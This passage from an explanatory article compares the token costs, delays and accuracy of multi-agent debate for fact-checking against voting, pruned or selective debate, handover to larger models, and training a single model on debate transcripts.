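| Small model, one call with documents | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Small model, one-round debate | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| Small model, three rounds and a judge | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 3.61 |
| Large model from memory | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Large model, one call with documents | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.36 | 4.36 |

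With the newer pair, even the full debate costs less than one Astra call with documents. But GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so a Sol call with the same documents would cost 1.84 cents, including the search. A Luna debate would be cheaper than that only if it ended in the first round.

In either pair, the cheapest way to use search is to have the small model read both sets of documents in one call. A full debate costs about three and a half times as much, and its effect on accuracy is unknown.

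The fees in the table only roughly indicate what Tool-MAD would cost. Jeong and colleagues used Tavily for web search, which sets its own prices, and their Wikipedia collection has no fee per search but needs a server. When used with GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's search tool also charges for a fixed 8,000 tokens of search results per call, or about 0.12 cents, while the example assumes 1,500 tokens of documents. Newer models may reason at length before they answer, which would raise the cost of writing on both sides.

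Any such calculation goes out of date quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% three weeks after launch but didn't change the price of the most powerful version, so the price ratio between them grew about fivefold. The choice of small model matters as much, since GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range model, costs ten times as much as Luna.

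Discounts for repeated text favour voting over debate. When a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI charges half the normal price for that text with GPT-4o-mini and a tenth with Luna. All the samples in a vote can share one long prompt. Tool-MAD's prompt puts the documents after the opponent's answer, which changes every round, so the documents don't get the discount from one round to the next.

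### Waiting for the rounds

The two agents can work at the same time, but most steps within a round have to wait for the one before. A model must write the query, answer from the documents, split the answer into statements and check them, in that order. It can write the relevance questions while the faithfulness check is running. Each round therefore takes four calls in a row, and a full debate with a judge takes 13, plus three waits for search results.

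The samples in a vote don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. This is one reason Ferreira and colleagues' debates took 1.6 times as long as their nine-sample votes.

Running the calls in sequence also makes it harder to use discounts for slow service. In November 2026, OpenAI took 30% off eligible background requests that could wait up to two hours, and 40% off those that could wait up to eight. A full debate would have to send 13 requests one after another, so it could take 26 hours with the 30% discount and more than four days with the 40% discount. Those delays might be acceptable for checking an archive of old claims, but not for a newsroom.

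### Stopping early and sending fewer messages

When Tool-MAD stops after the first round, it saves 21 of the 31 calls and four of the six searches. But three of the five calls each agent makes only produce the scores, and in the example they account for about 60% of the first round's token cost. Stopping whenever the agents' labels match, regardless of the scores, would cut that round's token cost from 0.22 to 0.08 cents. It would also avoid paying for another web search when the agents agree but one score is low. It could reduce accuracy, though, since the scores raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points in Jeong and colleagues' tests.

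Agents can also save tokens by skipping redundant messages. *S2-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits five agents into groups and uses a program to compare their final answers. An agent reads only the answers that differ from its own and from those it has already seen. If there are none, it stays silent. The debate ends when all the agents agree, or with a vote after four rounds.

On school-level maths problems, this cut GPT-4's token use by 94.5%, from 50,400 to 2,780 per question, with no loss of accuracy. The savings were smaller on harder questions, and only about half with GPT-3.5 on competition maths. GPT-4o-mini used 84% fewer tokens on the same kind of problems, but its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.7%.

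Zeng and colleagues write that the largest drop in accuracy was less than 2%, but their own results show GPT-4 falling from 90.8% to 88.1% on MMLU. Their tests with parts of the method removed also suggest that skipping messages lowers accuracy. When GPT-3.5 agents could read the repeated messages, accuracy on school maths rose from 85.6% to 87.6%, and token use nearly tripled. Removing early stopping made little difference to token use, because agents who agreed were already silent.

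The 94.5% saving is also measured against a debate that used a very large number of tokens. With a single call per question, GPT-4 got 92.8% of the school maths questions right, using 380 tokens on each. The pruned debate scored 94.2% and used seven times as many tokens. Most of those would have gone on the five first answers, which a simple vote needs too.

Nguyen and colleagues use a model as the filter. It reads every answer and passes on the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority. With four Qwen2.5-3B agents, average accuracy rose from 54.3% in ordinary debate to 64.0% with the filter, while a vote over the agents' first answers scored 61.4%. These results are better evidence that the filter improves accuracy than that it makes debate more efficient. The filter removed between 6% and 32% of the messages, but the extra model call made debates 3% to 14% slower.

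Neither method would save many tokens in Tool-MAD, because each agent has only one opponent. In the example, that opponent's answer takes up 200 tokens, while the documents take up 1,500. Shortening the documents would save more than filtering the messages.

### Debating only the uncertain cases

A program could first take a vote among a few samples and hold a debate only if they disagree. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested this on 300 MuSiQue questions with two models of about 8 billion parameters. The vote used three calls. If all three samples gave different answers, two agents and a moderator held a debate, which used seven calls.

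| Model | Always vote | Always debate | Debate only if all three differ | Share debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 25 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0 | 47.0 | 50.7 | 31 |

Selective debate beat the better fixed method by 1.3 and 1.7 points, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. It averaged about five calls per question, compared with seven for always debating. Starting with a three-call vote and sending only some questions to a seven-call debate uses fewer calls than always debating as long as fewer than 57% of questions go to debate, since 3 + 7 × 0.57 is about 7.

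Choosing perfectly between the vote and the debate would have given 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral. The rule captured only 11% of the possible gain with Llama and 19% with Ministral.

| Llama's three answers | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled a right vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

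Debate corrected mistakes in every group, but when all three answers differed it rarely did harm. Disagreement therefore shows where debate is safe more than where it is useful. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected, 31 were ones the rule never sent to debate, because at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer. (The abstract describes these 66% as unanimous votes, but the table shows that only 17 of the 47 were.)

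The rate of harm is low partly because debate had few right answers to spoil. When all three answers differed, Llama's vote was right on only about 12 of 74 questions, and Ministral's on about 18 of 93. Debate still spoiled nine of Ministral's right answers, or about half.

Asking the model to find its own mistakes didn't solve the problem. When Llama was prompted to criticise its answer and choose whether to change it, it changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, including the right ones. The wording of the prompt may have caused this.

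In fact verification, the same weakness would mean that a claim isn't debated whenever the cheap samples make the same mistake. Tool-MAD is partly protected because its two initial answers come from different sources.

### Passing hard cases to a larger model

When the cheap agents disagree, a program could ask a larger model instead of continuing the debate. In the example, GPT-4o could read the documents from round one for another 1.00 cent, while two more rounds and the judge would cost about 2.6 cents, mostly in search fees. If 40% of claims went to GPT-4o, the average cost would be 1.62 cents per claim, compared with 2.00 for sending it every claim. With Luna and Astra, finishing the debate would cost less (2.4 cents) than asking Astra (3.4 cents). Jeong and colleagues did not test this handover, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

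The closest evidence comes from *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for long research tasks, not a debate. A large model plans the task and a small one takes over. At each step, the small model reports whether it is making progress. If it isn't, the large model works for a few steps and then hands the task back. The large model's turns get longer after repeated failures.

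On 289 web research questions in Chinese, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.3%, a 38-billion-parameter model scored 34.6%, and the two together scored 33.9%. The pair ran 1.36 times as fast as the large model alone. Another pair scored 22.5%, against 25.5% for its large model alone, and ran 1.5 times as fast. Switching between models at random gave far lower scores, so the small model's reports of being stuck were useful for deciding when to switch.

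These savings are in time on the researchers' own hardware, and the savings in money could be quite different. It may also be harder to detect when a fact-checker needs help. A failed search is an obvious sign, but a misleading document can make a wrong label look well supported.

### Training one model on debates

A user with many claims to check could pay for debates once, during training, and then use a single model. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) did this in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* with six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

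1. Several agents debate each training question, and the program records the answer they settle on.
2. The program removes the back-and-forth and keeps the useful reasoning steps.
3. Training rewards a single model mainly for reaching the agreed answer, with smaller rewards for correct format and brevity. It uses no answer key.
4. The trained model answers new questions in one call.

The trained models averaged 1.1 points above a three-agent debate and about 5 points above their own scores before training, across two sets of maths problems and one set of science questions. They scored below the debate in 5 of 18 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for more than half of the average lead over the debate. Most of the benefit came from the first cycle of training, and the smallest models lost accuracy in a second cycle.

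Training a model on debate transcripts saves a heavy user the most, because later questions no longer need a debate. But the training has an upfront cost, since each pass used about 8,000 transcripts, or 2 million tokens. Suppose training cost $500 and the resulting model cost as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The savings on tokens would cover the training cost after about 64,000 claims if the model replaced the full debate in the example, or about 310,000 if it replaced debates that end after one round. A new user couldn't do this with GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

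Srivastava et al. compared their models with the untrained versions and with debate, but not with a model trained on majority votes. Votes would be cheaper to collect, and a model trained on them might learn the same things. Training on agreement is also risky for fact verification, because it rewards the model for repeating any mistake the debaters shared. He et al. avoided this risk by training their judge on the correct verdicts, but that requires claims that people have already checked.
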